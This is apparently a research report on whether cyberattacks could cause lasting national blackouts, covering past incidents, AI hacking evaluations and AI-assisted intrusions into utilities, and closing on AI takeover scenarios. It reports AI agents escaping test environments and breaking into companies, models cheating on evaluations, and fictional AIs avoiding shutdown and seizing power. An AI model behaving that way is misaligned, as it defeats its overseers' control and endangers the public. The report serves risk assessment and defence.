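Operators ended the 2015 blackout in Ukraine and kept water flowing in Plymouth, Minnesota, by running equipment manually. Those efforts lasted hours or days, and there is much less evidence that operators could keep going for weeks.

In the 2026 SANS survey, only 15% of 696 practitioners said their organisation could fully sustain safe production by hand, without central computer control, for more than 48 hours. According to Zorz, another 34% said it could partly do so and 40% did not know. The remaining 11% presumably said it could not. Even if every organisation in the "don't know" group could fully do so, the total would be only 55%.

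Security leaders were far more confident. All who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers completely compromised the office network. The leaders and their engineers answered different questions, though Zorz presents the results as a disagreement. A plant might keep running without its office computers and still struggle without its central controls. Of the leaders, 62% expected to depend on manual operation only temporarily, which could mean less than 48 hours. SANS warns that few leaders took part.

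In 2023 the SANS Institute found that 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running their engineering systems in a reduced or manual way during a cyberattack. This earlier figure looks more encouraging, but a plan may cover only an afternoon, and staffing it for a week is much harder than having one.

In Ukraine in 2015, attackers switched off at least 27 substations. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or about 113 people for 27 substations. A hundred times as many substations would need more than 11,000 people who know the equipment. In practice, crews can move between sites and work overtime, but not indefinitely.

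Experienced staff are already scarce. In the SANS survey, 68% of organisations said that losing one or two key people would delay their incident response or put it at serious risk. While 83% of leaders said their exercises had to include the office IT security team, only 58% said the same of plant managers and frontline operators, who would run the plant by hand.

Operators that practise recovery expect to recover faster. Among organisations that test their recovery plans every year and include control systems in them, 46% thought they could restart their most important facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Practice probably helps, but well-run organisations are also more likely to practise, and nobody checked these estimates.

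Equipment suppliers are another possible bottleneck. Muncaster reports that 58% of organisations would have to shut down within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared, though this matters less for a one-week outage like GovAI's blackout. More immediately, a supplier with enough engineers to rebuild one customer's controls may not have enough for a hundred customers at once. The longest shutdown in the survey lasted a year, so recovery can go very badly even at a single organisation.

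These figures are only a rough guide to essential services, because the survey also covers industries such as manufacturing. A factory that can't run by hand for two days may lose a lot of money without endangering anyone. Many waterworks have simple pumps that staff can work themselves. A count of the large power and water companies that could run by hand for a week would be more useful, but nobody has published one.

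The reserves would also take a long time to improve. In The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), John Strand, who owns a security firm, says that operators cannot easily replace control systems that have been running for decades, or even isolate some of them without causing serious problems.

Automation could erode the reserves further. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that human operators are a barrier between an attacker's commands and their physical effects, and also help systems recover. It warns that putting more AI into critical systems could weaken both protections. A third of the organisations in the 2026 SANS survey were using AI or other automation to cope with staff shortages, most often to detect threats and faults. That use does not remove the workers who can start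 a pump by hand, but a utility that let them go would depend more on the computers an attacker is trying to disable.

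## Has nobody done it because it is hard, or because nobody wanted to?

No hacker has caused a nationwide, lasting outage. Such an attack may be too hard, or the few governments that could attempt it may have had good reasons not to. The difference matters a lot for AI, because an AI seeking control might not share those reasons.

A government that blacked out a rival country would kill civilians and risk retaliation. It would also reveal, and probably lose, access that had taken years to gain. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), also warned in BuzzFeed News' *U.S. Hacked Into Iran's Critical Civilian Infrastructure For Massive Cyberattack* that other countries will feel entitled to do whatever the United States does. An AI would have no cities to lose to retaliation and might not care about civilians or precedents, but it would still need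 to keep its access secret until it was ready to attack.

The lack of an attack is evidence of difficulty only if someone able to carry it out would probably have done so. Suppose, for illustration, that some state initially had a 50% chance of having the ability. The table shows how far that chance should fall when no attack comes.

| Chance that a capable state would have attacked by now | Chance that a state is capable, given that none has attacked |
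|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 80% | 17% |

The top row probably describes peacetime best, so decades without an attack are very weak evidence that one is impossible. Wars provide better evidence, because a government that is already bombing power stations has few reasons left not to hack them too.

### Nitro Zeus

Nitro Zeus is the closest thing on the public record to a plan for disabling many different kinds of systems together. Under that code name, the United States prepared in the early Obama years to disable Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid in case nuclear diplomacy failed and led to war. The makers of a documentary, *Zero Days*, uncovered the plan. *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) describes how The New York Times confirmed the outline through its own interviews. The White House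 and the Pentagon declined to comment.

BuzzFeed News, which saw the film and some of its research early, adds transport and industrial sites to the list of targets. The film's sources said that American operatives had already got into every system they needed, and that they checked almost every night that they still had access. Mazzetti and Sanger report that the Americans placed implants, or hidden programs, in Iranian networks. They also report that the plan would have required a lasting presence in a vast number of those networks, but they do not say the Americans had achieved all of that.

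The published figures for the effort differ by a factor of ten or more. The highest comes from Business Insider's *The US could have destroyed Iran's entire infrastructure*, which quotes a masked NSA insider from a film. The insider is played by an actor, whose lines are drawn from the testimony of CIA and NSA employees.

| | Mazetti and Sanger | BuzzFeed News | Business Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
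| People | Thousands at the peak | Hundreds | — |
| Money | Tens of millions of dollars | Hundreds of millions | Hundreds of millions, "maybe billions" |
| Time | Begun under President Bush, expanded in 2009 and 2010, shelved after the 2015 nuclear deal | Several years | — |
| Implants | Number not given | Hundreds of thousands | — |

BuzzFeed's figures fit together better. Employing 500 people for four years at $150,000 each per year would cost $300 million. Splitting $90 million among 2,000 people gives only $45,000 each for the whole project, probably less than a year's pay. Mazzetti and Sanger's figures could still be right if most of those people worked on the plan only briefly, or if the money didn't include salaries.

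Two hundred thousand implants could represent far fewer organisations, because each implant is a foothold on one computer and a large organisation has thousands of computers. With 500 staff, there would also be 400 implants per person, so software must have done most of the nightly checking.

People involved in the plan doubted that they could predict its effects. Planners told The New York Times that they had only a sketchy knowledge of how Iranian networks were connected, and that power grids were easier to turn off than to restart. One of the film's sources said an attack on part of a grid could accidentally black out the whole country. That risk would be a serious problem for a government that wanted to disable a few military districts, but not for an attacker who wanted a national blackout.

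The insider in the film went further and said people might be without power or clean water for weeks and many would die. That is possible if an attack damages equipment that is hard to replace.

The United States shelved Nitro Zeus because the nuclear deal made it unnecessary, so the decision doesn't suggest that the plan would have failed, though there is little evidence that it would have worked. The plan involved conventional weapons as well as cyberattacks. One participant described it as the largest "combined cyber and kinetic attack plan" the United States had assembled.

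### Hackers and missiles in Ukraine

Russia has attacked Ukraine's energy supply with both malware and missiles since 2022, and the missiles have done far more damage. In June 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russian strikes had destroyed nine gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand. The hackers who blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016 cut off about 0.2 gigawatts for just over an hour, whereas a ruined power station takes months or years to rebuild. Destroyed capacity and lost supply are slightly different measures, but that difference is much too small to explain a 45-fold gap.

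The wartime cyberattacks were only slightly more effective than the earlier ones. Of the two known attempts to cut the power in 2022, one failed and the other caused an outage of less than a day. Dragos reported that a cyberattack on a heating company in Lviv in January 2024 left about 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days. That was longer than any of the blackouts, but it affected only part of one city.

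Restraint explains this poorly. Russian hackers tried to black out more than two million people in Ukraine in April 2022, and Russian missiles began hitting power stations in large numbers that October. Russia might have wanted to keep the grid intact in the first weeks of the invasion, when it expected to take over the country.

Good defence is part of the reason nobody has done it. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told Congress that Ukraine's improved defences had blunted some of the most destructive attacks (Sutton, 2026, *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*). She credited part of this to American and private help, and her department has an obvious interest in saying so. Her account is still plausible, because Ukrainian engineers had been dealing with Russian hackers for seven years by the time of those attacks. A country attacked for the first time might do worse.

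In RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the British defence think tank, treats the overlap between the October 2022 cyberattack and missile strikes as deliberate coordination. If she is right, Russia used its hackers to add to the confusion caused by the missiles and never relied on them to disable the grid on their own.

### What cut the power in Caracas?

On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Parts of the city lost power, which President Trump attributed to "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped clear a path for the helicopters (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon’s new ‘non-kinetic effects cell’ bolsters Gen. Caine’s goal*). The New York Times then reported that cyber weapons had knocked out power, radar and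 handheld radios. Former officials and security experts told Axios that the blackout looked like a military cyber operation (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026).

Physical damage is a simpler explanation for the outages. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of heavy damage at three or more substations, including large bullet holes. Experts who saw them said this damage alone could have caused the outages. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm in wars, matched the damage to exact locations and quoted the state power company as saying that the damage had put several power lines out of service. Patrick Miller, who runs a security firm for electricity companies, asked why anyone planning to shoot at the substations would also need hackers.

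Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan engineer whose team was monitoring the situation, told CyberScoop that there had been no widespread blackout. The affected areas lost power for a couple of hours. CyberScoop's experts thought this pointed to physical damage, because operators can usually reverse a cyberattack quickly. But some customers waited up to six hours for power after the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, so a two-hour outage is weak evidence either way.

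Since then, officials have confirmed that hackers helped with the raid but not that they cut the power. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026) praised Cyber Command, which he leads, for contributing "cyber effects and intelligence", but did not say what the effects were. *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro* (Matishak, 2026) quotes the CIA's deputy director crediting the agency's hackers with helping to find Maduro.

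Both explanations could be partly true. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, suggested to CyberScoop that hackers might have cut the power briefly to let more missiles through, and that the missiles then kept it off. He thought the planners had probably needed months to find targets for the hackers but only days to find them for the weapons.

Even if hackers caused all of Venezuela's 2019 blackout, it would add little to what attackers had already achieved in Ukraine. Venezuela's grid was in such poor condition that, in most experts' view, a fire on the lines from one dam was enough to black out at least 18 states. Hurel points out that a grid like this is easier to disrupt but harder to disrupt in a controlled way.

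### The war with Iran

Eight weeks after the Caracas raid, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* reports Caine's claim that space and cyber operations had left Iran unable "to see, coordinate or respond effectively". Communications and air defence were two of the main targets of Nitro Zeus, though nobody has publicly connected it to this attack. Caine did not mention the power grid. His account comes from the attacking side, and outsiders can't easily separate the effects of hacking from those of jammers, satellites and bombs.

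The best-described operations were narrow. Israel had been watching Tehran through nearly all of its traffic cameras, and it disrupted mobile phones near the compound of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, so that his guards could not receive a warning. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, notes that this took years to prepare but was useful for only a few hours, because people under attack move to bunkers and change their habits.

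About four hours into the war, the Iranian government shut down the country's internet. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* puts connectivity at 4% of normal and attributes most of the drop to the government, though bombs may also have cut some cables. Uren thinks shutdowns may put a natural limit on cyberattacks in war, since the more effective the attacks are, the more likely the victim is to disconnect. A shutdown does limit a spy. An attacker who wants disruption might welcome one, but would also lose access to any system reachable only over the internet.

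Iran's response is in some ways a better test than Russia's attacks on Ukraine. Iran's leader was dead and the country had no practical way to bomb the American mainland, so it had a strong motive to use its hackers and few alternatives. It seems very likely that Iran was behind the July attacks on water systems, which reached many towns but caused mostly brief disruptions.

This doesn't show what a stronger attacker could do. *Iran's New Cyber Playbook Is to Create Real-World Havoc* (Political Wire, 2026), an excerpt from The Wall Street Journal, describes Iran as long regarded as less sophisticated than China, Russia and North Korea, though increasingly aggressive. Iran's hackers were also working under difficult conditions. Hurel's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* (RUSI) reports that Israel said on 4 March that it had bombed a compound containing the Revolutionary Guard's cyber headquarters.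 The internet shutdown probably also made it harder to work from inside the country.

Israel, which Iran could also hit with missiles, recorded about 1,600 cyber incidents in June 2025, during a short war between the two countries, and 4,800 after the 2026 war began. The News International's *Israel accuses Iran of ‘intensifying’ cyberattacks after US-Israeli offensive* (2026) calls this a surge, but if the 4,800 incidents were spread over the four months to late June, they average about 1,200 a month, fewer than in June 2025. The head of Israel's cyber agency called some of the attacking groups very skilled but said "we can handle them", according to The Express Tribune's *Iran cyberattacks on Israel surged in 2026, Israeli cyber chief says* (2026).

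In August, Iran threatened hacks and worldwide internet cuts if American strikes resumed (Combs, 2026, *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume*). Iran may have had a capability it hadn't used, or it may have been bluffing. Cyber threats are hard to judge because an attacker can't prove a capability without giving the victim a chance to fix the weakness it exploits, whereas a country can parade a missile and still fire it later.

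### Weak, saved, hidden or replaced by bombs

Maschmeyer would explain all this by saying that cyberattacks usually achieve little because they are slow to prepare and hard to control. If so, even a determined attacker with years of access should cause only small or short outages. Ukraine fits this prediction well. Hurel largely agrees about the difficulty. She writes that cyber operations are notoriously hard to scale and that bombs offer more certainty. But she thinks cyberattacks can matter a great deal in the first hours of a campaign, before the victim has time to adapt. The attack on satellite modems on the morning Russia invaded Ukraine is a good example.

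Others think states save their best access. At the start of the Iran war, former officials and cyber operators told Breaking Defense (2026) that they expected Cyber Command to spy more as the fighting went on and to save some important capabilities for particular moments. If states do this, investigators should keep finding intruders who have access and do nothing with it, as they did with Volt Typhoon. The largest cyberattacks should also come at the start of a war between major powers, but no such war has tested this.

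Saving access for years takes a lot of work, though. American operatives reportedly had to check theirs almost every night. Russia has also had several winters in which a national blackout in Ukraine would have been very useful. Even if it is saving its best access for a war with NATO, that wouldn't explain why its hackers have done so little in Ukraine, because access to Polish or German power companies is no use there.

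A third possibility is that the most successful attacks are still secret. If so, leaks and declassified documents should eventually show that hackers caused some outages now blamed on accidents or bombs. Nitro Zeus stayed secret for years, and the argument over Caracas shows how easily bombs can hide what hackers did. But secrecy could conceal only fairly small effects. A government might hide the cause of a two-hour outage in a few districts, but a week-long national blackout would attract investigators from all over the world.

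Finally, bombs may have made large cyberattacks unnecessary. If so, we would expect countries with enough missiles to use hackers mainly for spying and surprise, and countries that cannot bomb their enemy to rely on hackers to do the damage. Russia and the United States fit the first pattern, and Iran's campaign against American water systems fits the second.

The most likely answer combines the first and last of these. Cyberattacks are a poor way to destroy a power grid, so governments that have missiles use those instead. It is still unclear how much more hackers could do if a government depended on them completely. The best test would be a country that had first-rate hackers but no usable missiles, and badly wanted to disable an enemy's infrastructure. No such case exists, though it would be the closest comparison to an AI with no weapons of its own.

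### How much can the record rule out?

Past attacks firmly establish that a state team can at least cut the power at several companies within half an hour and damage equipment at more than 30 sites in a day. Nitro Zeus may have gone further and gained control access across a whole country's power, transport and communications, but the evidence for this is testimony from anonymous participants who never had to make the plan work.

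The upper bound depends on the attacker. Iran had a strong enough motive to attack the United States that the bottom row of the earlier table fits it, so it probably couldn't have caused a nationwide outage in 2026. Russia had as strong a motive in Ukraine, but it also had missiles, which puts it nearer the middle row. The top row still fits the United States and China. Neither has fought a war in which it needed hackers to black out a whole country, so they could be capable of much more than anyone has seen.

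Failed attacks are better evidence of difficulty than attacks that never happened, because restraint can't explain the failures. In three cases, state-backed attackers reached the equipment they needed but failed at or just before the last step. Hackers tried to disable protective relays in Kyiv, intruders accidentally shut down the Saudi plant, and Ukraine stopped an attempted blackout in April 2022.

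## How much does AI reduce the time and skill required?

In Kyiv and Saudi Arabia, state hackers reached dangerous equipment and then failed because they misunderstood it. AI would help attackers most if it could prevent such mistakes, but most of the evidence concerns earlier stages of an attack. AI has greatly sped up finding software weaknesses and breaking into poorly protected office networks. It has started to help with industrial equipment too, but no AI-assisted attack has been publicly confirmed to have cut off a town's power or water.

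Hackers already try using AI at every stage of an attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Between them, the account holders had used AI for all 14 categories of activity in MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques, from reconnaissance to damage. These figures don't show how often the AI's help worked.

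### Finding weaknesses

Some of the best measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to analyse a piece of software, according to Digital Today. A human expert might need about 12 hours, 70 times as long. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

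AISI also measures the length of task that models can finish with 80% reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure the limits of the best models. However, its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours, while the blackouts in Ukraine took months to prepare.

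An attacker who finds a flaw still has to turn it into a working attack. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported on a test that gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). The leading American models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 flaws. Chrome is one of the most studied programs in the world, so these results may not carry over to an obscure industrial controller.

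### Breaking into networks

The first well-documented state campaign to rely mostly on AI took place in September 2025. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. The group got into only a few of the organisations, where it stole information, and Anthropic did not report that it reached any control systems.

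In late November 2026 Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own). Four succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targets were critical infrastructure operators, and the attackers got into two of them without causing any major disruption. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, so they may not have been working for a state. Swiss NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026), a news page from the national cybersecurity agency, says only that the agents compromised the victims' IT systems. On that evidence, the attackers gained initial access to the two infrastructure operators but went no further.

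Four out of five is almost meaningless as a success rate, because some of the victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation whose defences stop an attack may never learn that an AI agent was behind it. The number of cases is also small compared with the 200 mandatory reports of cyberattacks that Swiss infrastructure operators filed in the first half of 2026 alone.

Reports from other countries suggest that the Swiss cases are part of a wider change. The Hacker News describes an Italian government bulletin on campaigns in which agents broke into many systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Some took internet-facing services offline, though the centre did not say whether any of these services belonged to infrastructure operators. It said the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, such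 as missing passwords, but more quickly, persistently and cheaply.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Tests on simulated networks show more clearly what AI can do without human help. AISI built two such networks. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial site.

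| Model | Corporate network | Industrial network |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| The two best closed models in the joint UK–US report | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | — |
| Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model | 1 of 10 | — |

The first version of Mythos Preview failed on the industrial network because it got stuck in the IT part, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with control systems. The later version was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

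As of 26 October, AISI's *Blog* (2026) listed no newer result for Cooling Tower, although AISI had tested stronger models in other ways. The best current models can probably do better than three in ten.

Real networks are harder to attack than AISI's test networks in some important respects. AISI gave the models network access at the start and built in a route to the goal. The tests had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI has also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which makes it harder to know how much skill a score reflects.

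Defences seem to matter. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, AI systems got through parts of realistic company networks and sometimes got past security software. But they struggled with long sequences of steps after the initial break-in, their results varied widely between attempts, and they left warning signs on defended networks.

Developers can try to stop customers from using their models for attacks, but they have much less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. In July AISI estimated that two other recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, keeping hackers from using the best closed models would delay their access to similar capabilities by months.

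### Understanding industrial equipment

In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks says that attackers used to need the device itself, or long hours with technical manuals, before they could interfere with an unfamiliar controller. A language model can now explain the manuals and write the code.

In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that hackers were using AI to write attack scripts for Siemens controllers. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A), says AI has "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time needed to write such scripts, but doesn't say by how much. It lists energy, water, chemicals and food among the most targeted American sectors.

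The hackers had changed data on controllers as well as reading it, which suggests they had control access to at least some of them. The agencies think the hackers were mostly studying their targets and preparing for later attacks. The advisory does not describe any resulting disruption, identify the hackers, or give the number of sites they reached. Many of the weaknesses were familiar, such as controllers connected to the internet with their factory passwords unchanged. AI made these easier to exploit, but disconnecting the controllers from the internet would still have blocked this route.

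In an earlier case at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, AI helped an intruder find the control systems from inside the office network. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analysed more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The unknown attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and build tools, and OpenAI's models for analysis. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) adds that the attacker had got into the IT network in January 2026. The attacker then tried to reach the industrial side, using Claude to identify systems that led towards it and research how to get into them.

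AI could also weaken the protection that comes from unusual equipment. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that there might be only 12 of a given system in the world, so attacking it used to be too much work for too little gain. He thinks the system's rarity no longer matters when the work takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM".

A test by Forescout suggests this is far too optimistic for the harder kinds of work. Its researchers used AI to adapt an attack from one controller model to another by the same manufacturer. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $536 in AI fees, each more than 170 times Wieczorek's figure. The researchers also had to correct the AI's false leads and guide it out of dead ends. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they saw significant hurdles to doing this without human guidance.

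Still, $536 is very little for a government or a criminal gang. The fee excludes the experts' time, which was the larger expense. If later models need less expert help, the cost of attacking unusual equipment will fall much faster than the price of the AI suggests.

### Ten models and 2,520 attack plans

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes the largest published test of industrial attack planning. Frenos, a security company, asked ten models to work out how to attack industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. The models made 2,520 attempts at a complete plan.

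| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three of the ten | Roughly 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Strangely, the models Frenos placed at the frontier did much worse than the best three. The frontier models' safeguards may have made them refuse, or Frenos may have put the best three in a separate category. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because Frenos has not named the models.

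These plans existed only on paper, and a plan that looks complete can fail at a real plant, as the attack on protective relays in Kyiv did. Frenos also gave the models information about their targets that real attackers have to steal. In Ukraine, collecting such information took months. The test therefore shows how well AI can use this information but doesn't measure how hard it is to get.

Frenos also sells simulated attacks on industrial networks, according to CIO Influence, so it benefits if customers worry about AI. But its co-founder, Harry Thomas, is probably right that the models would have done better with more sophisticated tools, because Frenos used a fairly simple setup.

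### Running many operations at once

AI could help attackers most when they are short of people. If it does 80–90% of the work, as in the espionage campaign, the same staff can handle five to ten times as many targets. One team could then prepare attacks on a hundred organisations in 20 to 40 months instead of about 17 years. This estimate assumes that AI could do as large a share of the work on control systems as it did in office networks, which nobody has shown.

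A faster intruder also has to stay hidden for less time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a careful human intruder has a 0.1% chance of being discovered each day and needs 200 days, while a clumsy AI agent has a 2% chance each day but needs only two days. The human would be caught about 18% of the time and the agent about 4%. If the agent attacked a hundred independent sites, staff at one or more of them would almost certainly notice, but the attack might be over before they could warn the others.

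In July 2026 OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human direction. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Hugging Face fended off the attack, but that this took real effort and open-weight models.

Leo Simonovich, an executive at Siemens Energy, writes in the trade magazine POWER that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments in separate incidents. Each time they broke into several companies, apparently while pursuing some other goal. Agents can evidently carry out an attack without a person directing it. But Hugging Face's systems are ordinary IT, and disabling a hundred utilities on a chosen day would also require preparing separately at each site and waiting until the rest were ready.

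### Causing a physical effect

Most attacks on industrial companies never reach the machinery. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes the security firm Kaspersky's review of about forty incidents from the second quarter of 2026. In the few that reached machinery, the result depended mainly on whether the attacker understood the equipment well enough to break it.

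An intruder at an Israeli food producer wrecked the compressors of a refrigeration system, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. They had to rework the whole system because the replacement compressors didn't match the originals. Physical damage at a single site can take days to repair even when the rest of the country is working normally and spare parts are available.

AI can supply general knowledge about refrigeration or pumps, but much of what an attacker needs is specific to one site. A model can't work out how long Braham's well pump can stop before the water tower runs low without the town's records or readings collected over time. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that several state-aligned groups were collecting this kind of information from inside their victims' networks in 2025.

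AI could make files stolen from suppliers much more useful. Spending one minute on each of the nearly 850,000 files that hackers leaked from Micro-Comm would take a person about seven years of full-time work, but AI agents could sort them far more quickly. Thefts from suppliers may therefore become the easiest way to learn about many sites, though drawings can be out of date and configuration files don't show physical faults such as a sticking valve.

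Testing is another obstacle. The attackers who caused the 2015 blackout in Ukraine probably practised on their own equipment first, and Stuxnet's makers obtained real centrifuges. When Forescout's researchers tried to extend their AI-assisted attack, they ruined the controller. A laboratory can buy a new one, but the same mistake in a real plant could alert the staff before the attacker was ready. Testing matters more for precise, planned damage than for crude disruption, because an attacker who only wanted to break controllers might not mind ruining one.

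Public reports describe these AI-assisted operations as stopping at the following levels:

| Case | What AI did | Highest level shown |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | 80–90% of the work against about 30 organisations | Foothold at a few, with theft of information |
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Planned the intrusion, wrote tools and looked for control systems | Foothold; attempt to go further |
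| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Wrote attack scripts | Control access likely at some sites |
| Switzerland, November 2026 | Carried out the break-ins | Foothold at four organisations, including two infrastructure operators |

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. When AISI let several models examine its live systems, they found critical flaws that nobody had known about, and AISI's engineers fixed them. The method that produced the most serious findings also produced the most false alarms, so the results still had to be checked by an experienced engineer, which a small waterworks may not have.

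Finding flaws is much faster than fixing them, especially in control equipment, which utilities can't update on demand. Simonovich writes in POWER that AI can find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an incident. He expects many suppliers to fix only their current products and stop supporting older ones. His employer, Siemens Energy, sells security services, but his prediction makes economic sense because a supplier gains little from repairing a controller it stopped selling years ago, even if a town still depends on it.

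AI may help protect some of that old equipment in other ways. Wieczorek told Alspach that nobody could afford to build defences for a system with only 12 copies in the world, and that AI agents now make this practical. A tailored monitoring program that doesn't alter the controller could avoid much of the delay of changing its software. But the utility would first need to collect the data. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* says 30% of the incidents Dragos investigated in 2025 began with a hunch that something was wrong, and that in most cases nobody had recorded the evidence needed to confirm a cyberattack.

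The balance between attackers and defenders therefore varies by organisation. A large technology company can use AI to find a flaw in its own servers and fix it the same day. A waterworks has to wait for its supplier, its contractor and a safe time to stop the plant, while attackers face none of those delays. Until that changes, the most useful defences for a waterworks are those that work even while the flaw remains, such as taking controllers off the internet.

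### Which costs have fallen

Attackers need less hacking expertise and labour than they did two years ago, and can work on more targets in parallel. The evidence for all three changes is strongest for gaining an initial foothold in a system. Expertise in industrial equipment has also become easier to obtain, but nobody has measured by how much, and the Forescout test suggests that difficult jobs still needed a specialist.

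There is little evidence that AI has similarly reduced the time and skill needed to make up for missing site information or to test on real equipment. This limits how much the other savings can shorten an attack. Suppose, as another invented example, that an attack on one plant takes 30 weeks: 15 to break in and reach the control network, 10 to learn how the plant works and 5 to test the attack. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls to 16.5 weeks. Even if the first part took no time, the attack would still take 15 weeks.

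AI might also halve the time needed to learn how the plant works, which would bring the total down to 11.5 weeks. Testing would then take up almost half of that time. An attacker who skipped the tests could finish in 6.5 weeks but would be more likely to fail at the last step, as the attackers in Kyiv did. That trade-off is more attractive to someone who can attack many plants with little effort and doesn't need every attack to work.

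AI has so far done nothing to stop repair crews from restoring power. A worker who drives to a substation and closes a breaker by hand restores power just as quickly whether a person or an AI opened it. To keep the power off for a week, an attacker would have to destroy equipment faster than crews could replace it, or keep getting back into systems while staff tried to lock them out. AI agents might be good at regaining access, since they can work without rest and change methods within seconds. But crews can defeat them by disconnecting the computers and running the equipment by hand, as long as they have enough people.

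## Which assumptions in AI takeover scenarios survive this evidence?

Most of the best-known accounts of AI takeover don't require an AI to break into power, water and communications systems all at once. The AI usually wins by other means, such as a biological weapon or powers people have given it. The record of past cyberattacks is therefore weak evidence against those accounts, but much stronger evidence against a smaller group of scenarios in which AI agents disable infrastructure across a country or the whole world.

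### What the scenarios depend on

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. He assumes that training such an AI takes about 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for a year each. The AIs would first need servers that people couldn't shut down, perhaps rented by human allies. They might then infiltrate computers worldwide until they could disable most other people's equipment, but Karnofsky lists this as one option, along with building robots and developing weapons.

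In AI 2027, a fictional forecast, an AI called Agent-5 considers seizing power openly in late 2027 but decides against it because people could probably still "pull the plug". It instead wins the government's trust, takes on more and more authorised work, and directs the building of factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Its successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and no step of the plan requires breaking into many systems at once.

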